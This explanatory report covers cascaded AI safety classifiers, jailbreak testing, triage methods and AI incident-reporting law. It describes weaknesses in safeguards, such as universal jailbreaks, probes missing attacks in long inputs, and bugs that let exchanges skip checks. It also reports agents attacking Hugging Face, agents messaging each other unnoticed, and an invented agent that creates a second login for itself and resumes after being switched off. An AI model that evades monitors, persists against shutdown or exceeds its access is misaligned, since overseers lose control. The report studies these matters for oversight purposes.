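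- Stage one runs on every exchange at a third of a unit, which comes to 0.333 units per exchange.
- Stage two runs on a tenth of exchanges at 1 unit, which comes to 0.100 units per exchange.
- The total is 0.433 units, and 0.333 ÷ 0.433 is 77 percent.

The cascade costs less than half as much as running stage two on everything. Each stage-one check is cheap, but stage one accounts for 77 percent of the cost because it runs on every exchange. The team therefore looked for a cheaper stage one.

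### Activation probes

As a language model processes a text, it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. The activations encode what the model has extracted from the text so far, and the model normally discards them after use. An *activation probe* is a small program that uses activations to estimate whether the text is harmful.

To build the simplest kind, a linear probe, researchers take many exchanges already labelled harmful or harmless and find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful exchanges and low for harmless ones. To check a new exchange, the probe only has to multiply the activations, which the model has already calculated, by these weights and add the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per word or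 piece of a word. A separate small language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd word can produce a high score, so the team averaged the scores over 16 consecutive pieces of text when training the probe. They then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards. The best probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks, fewer than the small model previously used as stage one and nearly as few as the larger model. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is tolerable because this stage only refers exchanges for further checking.

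The probe and the larger model also tended to make different mistakes, so one can catch what the other misses. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores matched the larger model's less closely than the two language models' scores matched each other, and combining the probe with the larger model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. The final version of stage two averages the scores from the probe and the larger model, weighting the probe at 55 percent and the larger model at 45 percent.

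Cunningham and colleagues tested this version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, running it alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to stage two, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent, so stage two cleared more than 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. If the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade uses 0.055 units per exchange instead of 0.433, which matches the roughly eightfold saving the team reports.

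| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on message and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger model combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of the system it published in 2025, a fall of 87 percent. The table suggests that the cascade accounts for little of this fall, because Anthropic's newer build of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of queries, and the two-model cascade refused fewer than the final version. The probe clearly reduced the amount of computation required.

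At 10 million exchanges a day, a flag rate of 0.05 percent would produce 5,000 flags a day. If 100 of those exchanges were serious, at most 2 percent of the flags could be correct. This is workable in Anthropic's cascade because a flag leads to a refused answer and takes no staff time. A company that sent all 5,000 flags to human reviewers would need more than four times as many reviewers as in the earlier example.

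### Attempts to break it

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to defeat the system. They had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk weakness if it works on more than five of the eight and the answers are at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final version. They found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no method that worked on all eight questions.

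One weakness is too few to rank the versions with much confidence. Testers found five weaknesses in 569,000 queries to the two-model cascade. If the final version were equally weak, they would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The team had also changed some of the questions and the rewards since testing the earliest versions.

Paid testers are not the most capable attackers either. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, for the two-model cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. That result concerns the earlier cascade, but it shows how much a failure to find universal jailbreaks can depend on who did the testing.

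Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could leave the model open to attack, even when the classifiers themselves work. A cascade is especially vulnerable to such bugs at the first stage, because an exchange that doesn't reach the probe won't reach any later stage either.

### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind relies more on its first stage to classify requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores each request to detect those seeking help with cyberattacks. The system treats a request as harmless if its score falls below a lower cut-off and as an attack if it exceeds an upper one. It sends only the requests in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

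Because this probe can classify a request as harmful without a second check, its false alarms matter more than those of Anthropic's probe. When Kramár and colleagues chose their settings, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Anthropic could set its first stage to catch nearly everything, because a second check would clear most of the harmless exchanges it flagged.

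The cascade worked best when it sent only a small share of requests to the language model. Deferring about 8 percent gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone. Beyond a certain point, deferring more requests made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than the language model when the probe's score was extreme. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade could beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the margins of error are wide, so many of the apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

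The study also shows how a probe can fail on unfamiliar material. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99 percent of the attacks in very long inputs, because a short harmful passage hardly moved the average. The team's chosen design uses the highest average over any short stretch of text, and it missed 3 percent. In a cascade, stage two could not have caught most of the attacks that the simple probe missed, because it would never have received them. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

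OpenAI uses a simpler test at stage one. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a fast classifier determines only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules, decides whether the reply is dangerous enough to block. The classifier doesn't need to distinguish a biology student's homework from a request for help with a weapon, because both would go to stage two.

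Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the safety reasoner takes more computing power and time than an ordinary classifier. The reasoner is therefore better suited to a small share of traffic than to all of it, but it lets OpenAI change its rules without retraining a classifier.

For its more capable GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers. If a probe detects signs that a harmful reply is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check runs. The reply then continues or stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for that model, which was released in September.

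| Company | What stage one examines | What stage one can settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether an exchange looks harmful | That it is harmless |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a request looks like a cyberattack | That it is harmless, or that it is an attack |
| OpenAI | Whether a conversation concerns a sensitive field | That it does not |

OpenAI is unusual in publishing the sensitivity of a whole cascade. On deliberately difficult test cases, the GPT-5.6 system caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones in biology and 80.6 percent of those in cybersecurity. These figures are a poor guide to its performance on ordinary traffic, which contains easier cases.

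OpenAI's figures suggest that a second check can add surprisingly little. In cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9 percent of cases from the user's prompt and 79.8 percent from the model's reply. If the errors were unrelated, and a case counted as caught when either check flagged it, the two together would catch about 95 percent. The overall figure is 80.6 percent, barely better than checking the reply alone. OpenAI does not define the overall figure, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the two checks tending to miss the same cases.

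Outside testers had more success against OpenAI's cascade than Anthropic's testers had against the final version of Anthropic's cascade. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, though it had far more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it was shown, but the institute expected to find more. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria.

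False alarms can disrupt users' work even when no person reviews them. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems, and that some of the interrupted tasks might have no obvious link to cybersecurity. With GPT-5.6, users could retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

OpenAI's process for these two fields involves human reviewers mainly at the account level. An account that passes a certain level of risk may go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. This gives the cascade several chances to catch a persistent user. At the earlier example's 85.5 percent sensitivity, it would miss three serious exchanges in a row only 0.3 percent of the time if its errors were independent. But a program that misclassifies one of a user's exchanges is likely to misclassify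 others, so the real figure would be higher.

### When the first line should settle a case itself

Economists were studying the choice between solving a problem and passing it on long before AI companies faced it. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) treats it as a question of who in a firm should know what. In his model, front-line workers learn to solve common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, because teaching everyone to solve rare problems would be wasteful.

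In Garicano's model, front-line workers learn more and solve more problems themselves when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. They learn less and pass more problems on when specialists become easier to consult. AI makes both easier inside a cascade, because a company can train a better probe for stage one and also run stage two more cheaply. The model therefore does not determine whether stage one should pass on more or less. Human reviewers' time is not becoming cheaper in the same way, so the model implies that software should settle a growing share of cases before they reach people, as ChatGPT's new ability to end some conversations already allows.

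Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, study a single gatekeeper who diagnoses a customer's problem and can then try to solve it or refer it to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to succeed with more complex problems. Shumsky and Pinker derive the best referral rate for the firm from the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and the specialist. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, add that the best rate also depends on the cost of failure and the share of problems that are complex.

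A simplified calculation shows how these costs interact. Suppose an attempt by the gatekeeper costs *a*, a specialist costs *b*, and a failed attempt does harm worth *f* before the customer goes to the specialist anyway. If the gatekeeper succeeds with probability *p*, trying first costs *a* + (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *f*) on average, and referring at once costs *b*. Trying first is cheaper when

*p* > (*a* + *f*) ÷ (*b* + *f*)

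With a specialist who costs £100, the gatekeeper needs at least the following chance of success:

| Harm from a failed attempt | Attempt costs £20 | Attempt costs £5 |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 47% | 37% |
| £1,000 | 93% | 91% |

As first-line attempts become less expensive, the gatekeeper should take on harder problems and refer fewer. But the cost of an attempt hardly matters when failure would do serious harm. A company could reasonably let software handle spam on its own and still send possible threats to a specialist, however little the software cost to run.

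The calculation also assumes that someone notices the failure, which is unlikely when a probe misses a user's plan for an attack. For an exchange like that, the company has to weigh the cost of the next check against the expected harm of dismissing the case. The price of the probe is irrelevant to that decision because the company has already paid to scan the exchange. A cheaper probe lets the company scan more exchanges, but it doesn't justify dismissing more of them unless it is also more accurate.

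Anthropic's figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. When the team replaced the small model with a probe that needs almost no compute, the share of exchanges sent to stage two fell from about 10 to 5.5 percent. But the probe was also more accurate than the small model, and the team chose the thresholds, so the lower compute use may not have caused the drop.

These calculations leave out the effect of workload on human gatekeepers. *Gatekeepers at Work* uses records from a maternity hospital, where midwives look after women in labour and can refer them to doctors. When midwives had more patients each, they gave fewer epidurals to women with straightforward labours and referred more women to specialists. A sudden rise in flags could likewise change which cases human reviewers escalate, even if the cases were no different.

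Cheaper screening can also create more work for human reviewers. If the company in the example could afford to scan only a tenth of its exchanges, its reviewers would receive about 109 cases a day. When it scans all of them, reviewers receive 1,085 cases a day and the cascade finds 85.5 serious exchanges instead of about nine, but the company needs ten times as many hours of human review to act on them.

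## Sorting incident reports by urgency

An office that receives incident reports can usually read all of them, but it can't investigate them all on the day they arrive, so it has to rank them by urgency first. Emergency departments do the same with patients and call it triage. Researchers have checked millions of triage decisions against what later happened to the patients.

### How emergency departments rank patients

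Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A nurse meets each patient on arrival and works through up to four questions:

1. Does the patient need life-saving treatment immediately? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation dangerous, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means level 5, and one means level 4.
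4. If the patient needs two or more, are the pulse, breathing or oxygen readings in a dangerous range? If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise the patient is level 3.

A resource is a kind of test or treatment, such as blood tests, an X-ray or an injected drug. Five blood tests count as one resource, and tablets or crutches count as none. A man with a twisted ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4, while a woman with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3 unless her vital signs are alarming. The top two levels are based on danger and the bottom three on how many resources the patient will need, and the nurse has to predict both within minutes.

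*Under-triage* means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and *over-triage* means rating them as more urgent. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They wrote a program that judged each decision by the patient's later treatment. A level 3 patient who later needed a critical treatment, such as help with breathing, counted as under-triaged, and one who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged. Clinicians who checked 200 records by hand agreed with the program in 96 percent of cases.

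| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Under-triage | 3.3% of visits |
| Over-triage | 28.9% of visits |
| Sensitivity (patients needing critical treatment whom nurses placed at level 1 or 2) | 65.9% |
| Specificity (other patients whom nurses placed at levels 3 to 5) | 83.4% |

Under-triage looks rare only because few patients are critically ill. Nurses placed about a third of critically ill patients at level 3 or a less urgent level, including stroke patients at level 4 and patients with septic shock at level 3. The published figures imply that about 3 percent of all patients needed critical treatment, as did only about 11 percent of those at levels 1 and 2. Many of the other patients at these two levels were still placed correctly, because level 2 also covers severe pain and conditions that could suddenly worsen.

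The over-triage figure overstates the nurses' errors. The program judged visits in hindsight, and it counted a mistake even when a patient needed one test instead of the expected two. Sax and colleagues also applied a stricter definition, under which about a quarter of the over-triaged visits and a third of the under-triaged ones were meaningful errors. By that definition, meaningful under-triage occurred in about 1.1 percent of all visits. The study did not examine whether the errors harmed anyone, and it predates the scale's current version, released in 2023.

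Children were harder to rank. MDedge's *How common pediatric emergency mistriage* summarises a study of more than 1 million visits in the same region. Nurses over-triaged 58.5 percent of children, under-triaged 7.4 percent and ranked 34.1 percent correctly.

*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez et al., 2018) examined 96,071 adult visits in Brazil, using the levels physicians assigned afterwards as the standard.

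| Level on arrival | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Not reported | 8.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 18.4% | Not reported |

The Brazilian and Californian figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies defined an error differently. Sax and colleagues found that earlier estimates of the scale's total error rate ranged from 12 to 45 percent, partly because definitions of an error varied. An incident office that wants to measure its own accuracy should decide in advance which later events would prove a rating wrong.

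### Who must report AI incidents

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with reporting duties (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

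California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of the most powerful AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another authority that can act within 24 hours, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

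Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

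These conditions are too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

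New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, and will then have 72 hours to report an incident. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Greek News USA's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*.

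Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally report to a national authority, but a company that developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it usually reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

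Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably covers few systems or none so far. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendment postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their designs change significantly.

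The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025) and planned to finish the guidance during 2026 (European Office of Cyprus, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). Under the draft, companies have to report breaches of fundamental rights only if the breaches are significant and large in scale (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025).

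Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds detail, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* outlines.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
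| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Formally, but high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
| EU, most powerful models | No fixed limit in the act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Yes |

Article 73 sets a shorter deadline for reporting disrupted infrastructure than for reporting a death. This makes sense if reports are ranked by urgency, because an authority may still be able to limit a power cut but can't reverse a death. The weakness is that a system that has killed one person could kill another within the ten days allowed for reporting the first death.

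The reporting duty for powerful models was already tested when OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes doubts about whether the act even covers models that escape from a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The companies' earlier reports evidently hadn't given the Commission a full count.

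All these laws leave the first sorting to the companies. In California the 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and in New York the 72 hours start when it determines that one has occurred. Someone in the company has to recognise the event before either period begins. The OpenAI staff who noticed agents exchanging messages in May didn't realise it was important, and an observation like that wouldn't start the 72 hours in New York.

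The laws give officials little guidance on ranking the reports they receive. EU authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report. California's emergency office must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public, so it can sort reports by sender before considering their content. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have. Outsiders will have trouble finding out, because the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). In 2027, the office will begin publishing its own reports on incidents.

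### Proposals for better reporting

Most proposals focus on what a report should contain. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in 2025, lists 29 items, seven of them compulsory, in eight groups so that countries can compare incidents. Severity is one of the items, but the framework has no triage step. It does not assign anyone to read reports first or set rules for sending them to experts.

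The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a similar list in 2025, in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase want every mandatory report to cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. Their proposal has no triage step either. A standard form would make triage easier, because a first reader could compare the same facts across reports, but someone would still have to decide which facts matter most.

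Wei and Heim identify seven choices in setting up an institution to receive incident reports, including who submits reports, who receives them, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. They also draw lessons from nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. Triage would be part of what happens after a report arrives, but they do not prescribe a procedure for it.

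Whether the agency receiving reports can also punish companies directly affects triage. If it can, companies have a reason to describe incidents in the mildest accurate terms, and a first reader who ranks reports by their wording will rank these too low. An agency without that power may get franker reports but can do less about the incidents.

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan come closer to separating intake from expert analysis in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also from 2025. They argue that investigators often can't explain an agent's behaviour from public information and need its activity logs, technical documentation and details of the tools it used. Much of this material is sensitive, so they recommend that companies keep it and hand it over when investigators ask. The initial report can then be short. But the proposal has no rule for deciding which reports to investigate.

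*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, addresses triage most directly. It covers flaw reports, in which outside researchers describe a weakness that could cause harm even if it hasn't yet. The paper proposes a standard form to help companies reproduce and triage flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared centre to pass reports to every company that may be affected. A shared centre would help because the same trick often works on several companies' models. Each company would still rank the reports it received, so two companies could give the same flaw different priorities.

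### One report from arrival to expert

An invented case shows what a first reader would have to do. A bookkeeper at a pharmacy chain writes to a state's incident office about the AI agent that orders the chain's stock. After finishing an order, the agent created a second login for itself. The bookkeeper adds that the company has deleted the login and that no medicines are missing.

According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information, New York's form will have four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the event involved a developer's internal use of a model. Under the second item, the bookkeeper writes that they aren't sure the event qualifies.

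At intake, a junior reader checks that the report concerns an AI system and records it. Before anyone rates the case, the reader should also ask the developer to preserve the agent's logs, because companies may routinely delete logs and nobody can recreate them. Under a related rule in Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes.

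**Severity rating.** Suppose the office uses a five-level scale adapted from emergency departments.

| Level | Emergency patient | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment now | Someone is in danger, or the system is still causing harm that people could stop |
| 2 | Should not wait | The harm could return or spread |
| 3 | Needs two or more kinds of resource | Needs two or more kinds of work, such as reading logs and interviewing users |
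| 4 | Needs one | Needs one |
| 5 | Needs none | Needs none |

The junior reader sees a deleted login and no loss. One call to the developer should settle the matter, so the reader chooses level 4.

**Merging duplicates.** A search finds two other reports. The pharmacies' computer contractor has described the same login. Nine days earlier, a university complained that its purchasing software "comes back after we switch it off". The university's product has a different name, but both products run on the same agent.

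The reader has to treat the university's complaint and the contractor's report differently. Suppose the bookkeeper's report alone had a 2 percent chance of revealing a serious fault, or odds of 1 to 49, and that a matching complaint from an unconnected organisation is 20 times as likely if such a fault exists as if it doesn't. The university's complaint then raises the odds to 20 to 49, or 29 percent. The contractor's report describes the same event as the bookkeeper's, so it adds almost no evidence. A reader who mistook it for a third independent case would multiply by 20 again and arrive at 89 percent.

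At 29 percent, with other customers possibly exposed, the case belongs at level 2. The office should therefore look for duplicates before it finalizes the rating, or rate the case again after merging them.

The Hugging Face attack shows that such matches can be hard to find. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that on July 16 Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems, while OpenAI knew which models were involved and what they had been doing before the attack. An office that filed the two accounts as separate incidents would have recorded the damage and its cause in different files.

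**Assignment to an expert.** The case should go to someone who investigates agents, even though the word "login" suggests a computer security specialist. Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause for an agent's behaviour, and each requires different knowledge to investigate. The agent's training may have taught it to keep its access, a supplier's website may have contained hidden instructions to create the login, or the agent may have misunderstood a request to "make sure ordering never stops". A security specialist should also check whether anybody used the login.

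The junior reader could not have judged most of this from the form.

| In the report | How a junior reader may take it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The company deleted the login | The problem is over | Whether the agent created others |
| No medicines are missing | There was no harm | Whether anyone used the login |
| The name of the ordering software | Only one product is involved | Which other products run on the same agent |
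| The date | The agent first did this then | Whether someone merely first noticed it then |

More training would help with some of these gaps, because a reader can learn to ask whether there were other logins. But only the developer knows which products run on the agent, so a junior reader needs a way to get that information before dismissing a case.

### Errors likely to recur

Readers could start by marking what the system did, what access it had and whether it is still running, and rate the case on those facts. A reader who has only the text will be tempted to rank a report by how alarming it sounds instead. Sax and colleagues did not test whether nurses make this mistake, but some of the patients they describe suggest how it could happen. A stroke can be painless and look undramatic even when the patient urgently needs a drug to dissolve a clot. Similarly, "the chatbot told me it wants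 to escape" will usually sound worse than "the agent made a second login", although the second describes an action the system took. Fluent writing is also a poor guide to urgency, because anyone can have a chatbot write the report.

Readers who are unsure will probably also overuse the middle of the scale. Nurses in the Californian study put 61 percent of patients at level 3. If an incident office put that share of its reports at level 3, it would still have to decide which of them to open first.

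Nurses also missed warning signs in patients' records. Of the level 3 patients who turned out to need one of the more critical drugs, about half needed concentrated sugar solution, which doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, and Sax and colleagues suggest the computer could alert the nurse to such prescriptions. An incident office's software could likewise look up the product in each report and show the reader which model it runs on, what the agent can access and whether anyone has complained before.

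After Sax and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age, other illnesses and vital signs, Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher risk of under-triage than White patients and a 4.6 percent higher risk of over-triage. For Black men compared with White women, the figures were 41.0 and 9.9 percent. Incident offices may make similar errors with people who report incidents but lack technical vocabulary or a company affiliation. California's distinction between developers and the public could make this worse, because most people harmed by an AI system are members of the public.

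Rankings may also depend on which office receives a report. The under-triage rate varied threefold among the 21 hospitals, even though all belonged to one organisation and used the same scale. AI incident reports will go to several American states, the AI Office and authorities in 27 EU countries, which have no common scale. These offices could measure how much their rankings differ by all rating the same set of invented reports.

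## Setting the threshold for referral

After ranking its reports, an incident office must decide which ones to send to an expert, and a reviewer who has read a flagged conversation must decide whether to escalate it or close it. Both need a *threshold*, the level of suspicion at which they refer a case. Lowering the threshold catches more serious cases but also refers more harmless ones, so the best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a serious case compared with referring a harmless one.

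### When a referral is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a case is serious, *h* the cost of a needless referral and *m* the cost of a miss. If the reviewer refers the case, the referral will prove needless with probability 1 − *p*, at an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *h*. If the reviewer closes it, the average cost is *p* × *m*. Referring is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

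and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*)

Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many needless referrals would be as bad as one missed cancer or one missed attack. They don't have to put a monetary value on a miss, because only the relative harm of the two errors matters.

| One miss is as bad as | Refer when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 needless referral | 50% |
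| 9 needless referrals | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 32 | 3% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Innocenti and colleagues derived the same rule for English GPs, in different terms. In their version, *h* is the price of the specialist's test, and *m* is what a severely ill patient loses by staying with the GP, minus that price.

Each tier needs its own threshold because a needless referral costs more at higher tiers. In the next table, a miss costs 10,000 units, and the other costs are invented.

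| Step | Cost if needless | Take the step above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a reviewer to read a conversation | 1 | 0.01% |
| Open an investigation | 20 | 0.2% |
| Tell the police | 500 | 4.8% |

A reviewer can therefore be right to escalate a case even if investigators rightly close it. OpenAI also uses different standards for different steps. In its April post on community safety, OpenAI promises to take action, such as revoking access, against people who try to use its tools to "potentially plan or carry out violence". It refers cases to the police only when the danger is credible and imminent.

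### The error rates that medicine accepts

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises GPs to refer adults urgently when their symptoms suggest a cancer risk of about 3 percent. If *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*) is 0.03, then *m* is 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32 times *h*. Of every 100 patients at exactly that risk, three have cancer and 97 do not, so GPs who follow the guidance refer about 32 patients without cancer for each one who has it.

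Before 2015, the guidance corresponded to a risk of about 5 percent, which implies that a miss was only 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. NICE chose the new figure to get earlier diagnosis without overloading clinics, and the ratio of 32 follows from that compromise, not from a valuation of the two errors. NICE's exceptions also fit the formula. It accepts a lower risk for children, who stand to lose more years of life, and for tests that a GP can order directly, which cost less than a specialist's time.

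A threshold of 3 percent applies to the least suspicious patient a GP should still refer. Many others have much stronger signs, so more than 3 percent of referred patients have cancer. In the English study of patients with warning signs, 9.9 percent of those with an urgent referral had cancer. An AI company whose police referrals had an average yield of 3 percent would therefore be referring many cases with a risk well below 3 percent.

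Trauma care sets its standard differently, by limiting both kinds of error. Ambulance crews must decide which injured people to take to a trauma centre, a hospital with surgeons ready for life-threatening injuries. The American College of Surgeons has long accepted under-triage (failing to take badly hurt people to a trauma centre) of up to 5 percent and over-triage (taking people who don't need one) of 25 to 35 percent.

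| | Taken to a trauma centre | Taken elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly hurt | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Less badly hurt | 315 | 585 | 900 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The yield is 95 out of 410, or 23 percent, so the trauma centre receives more than three patients who didn't need it for each one who did. Some hospitals instead define over-triage as the share of the trauma team's patients who didn't need the team. Under that definition, the same 35 percent would mean a yield of 65 percent. Using the trauma targets for AI cases therefore also requires using their definition of over-triage.

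Limits on error rates have an advantage over a threshold described in words because an auditor can check whether a system meets them. But the auditor needs to know what happened to the people who should have been referred and weren't. Hospitals can find out about badly injured patients who were treated elsewhere, because the other hospital has records of their injuries. An AI company rarely learns what happened to a user after it closed the case. It can also be impossible to meet limits on both missed cases and unnecessary referrals if the available signs don't separate the two groups well enough. Moving the threshold to meet one limit would then break the other.

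### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, as Bond recounts in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

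O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, based on the information it had at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

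The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), based partly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that about a dozen employees debated several days of chats about gun violence. Some saw the chats as a sign of possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI later confirmed this sequence of events, according to Mother Jones (2026).

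The plaintiffs in the lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Plaintiffs who filed complaints on September 2 also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role.

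| Step | Account of it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
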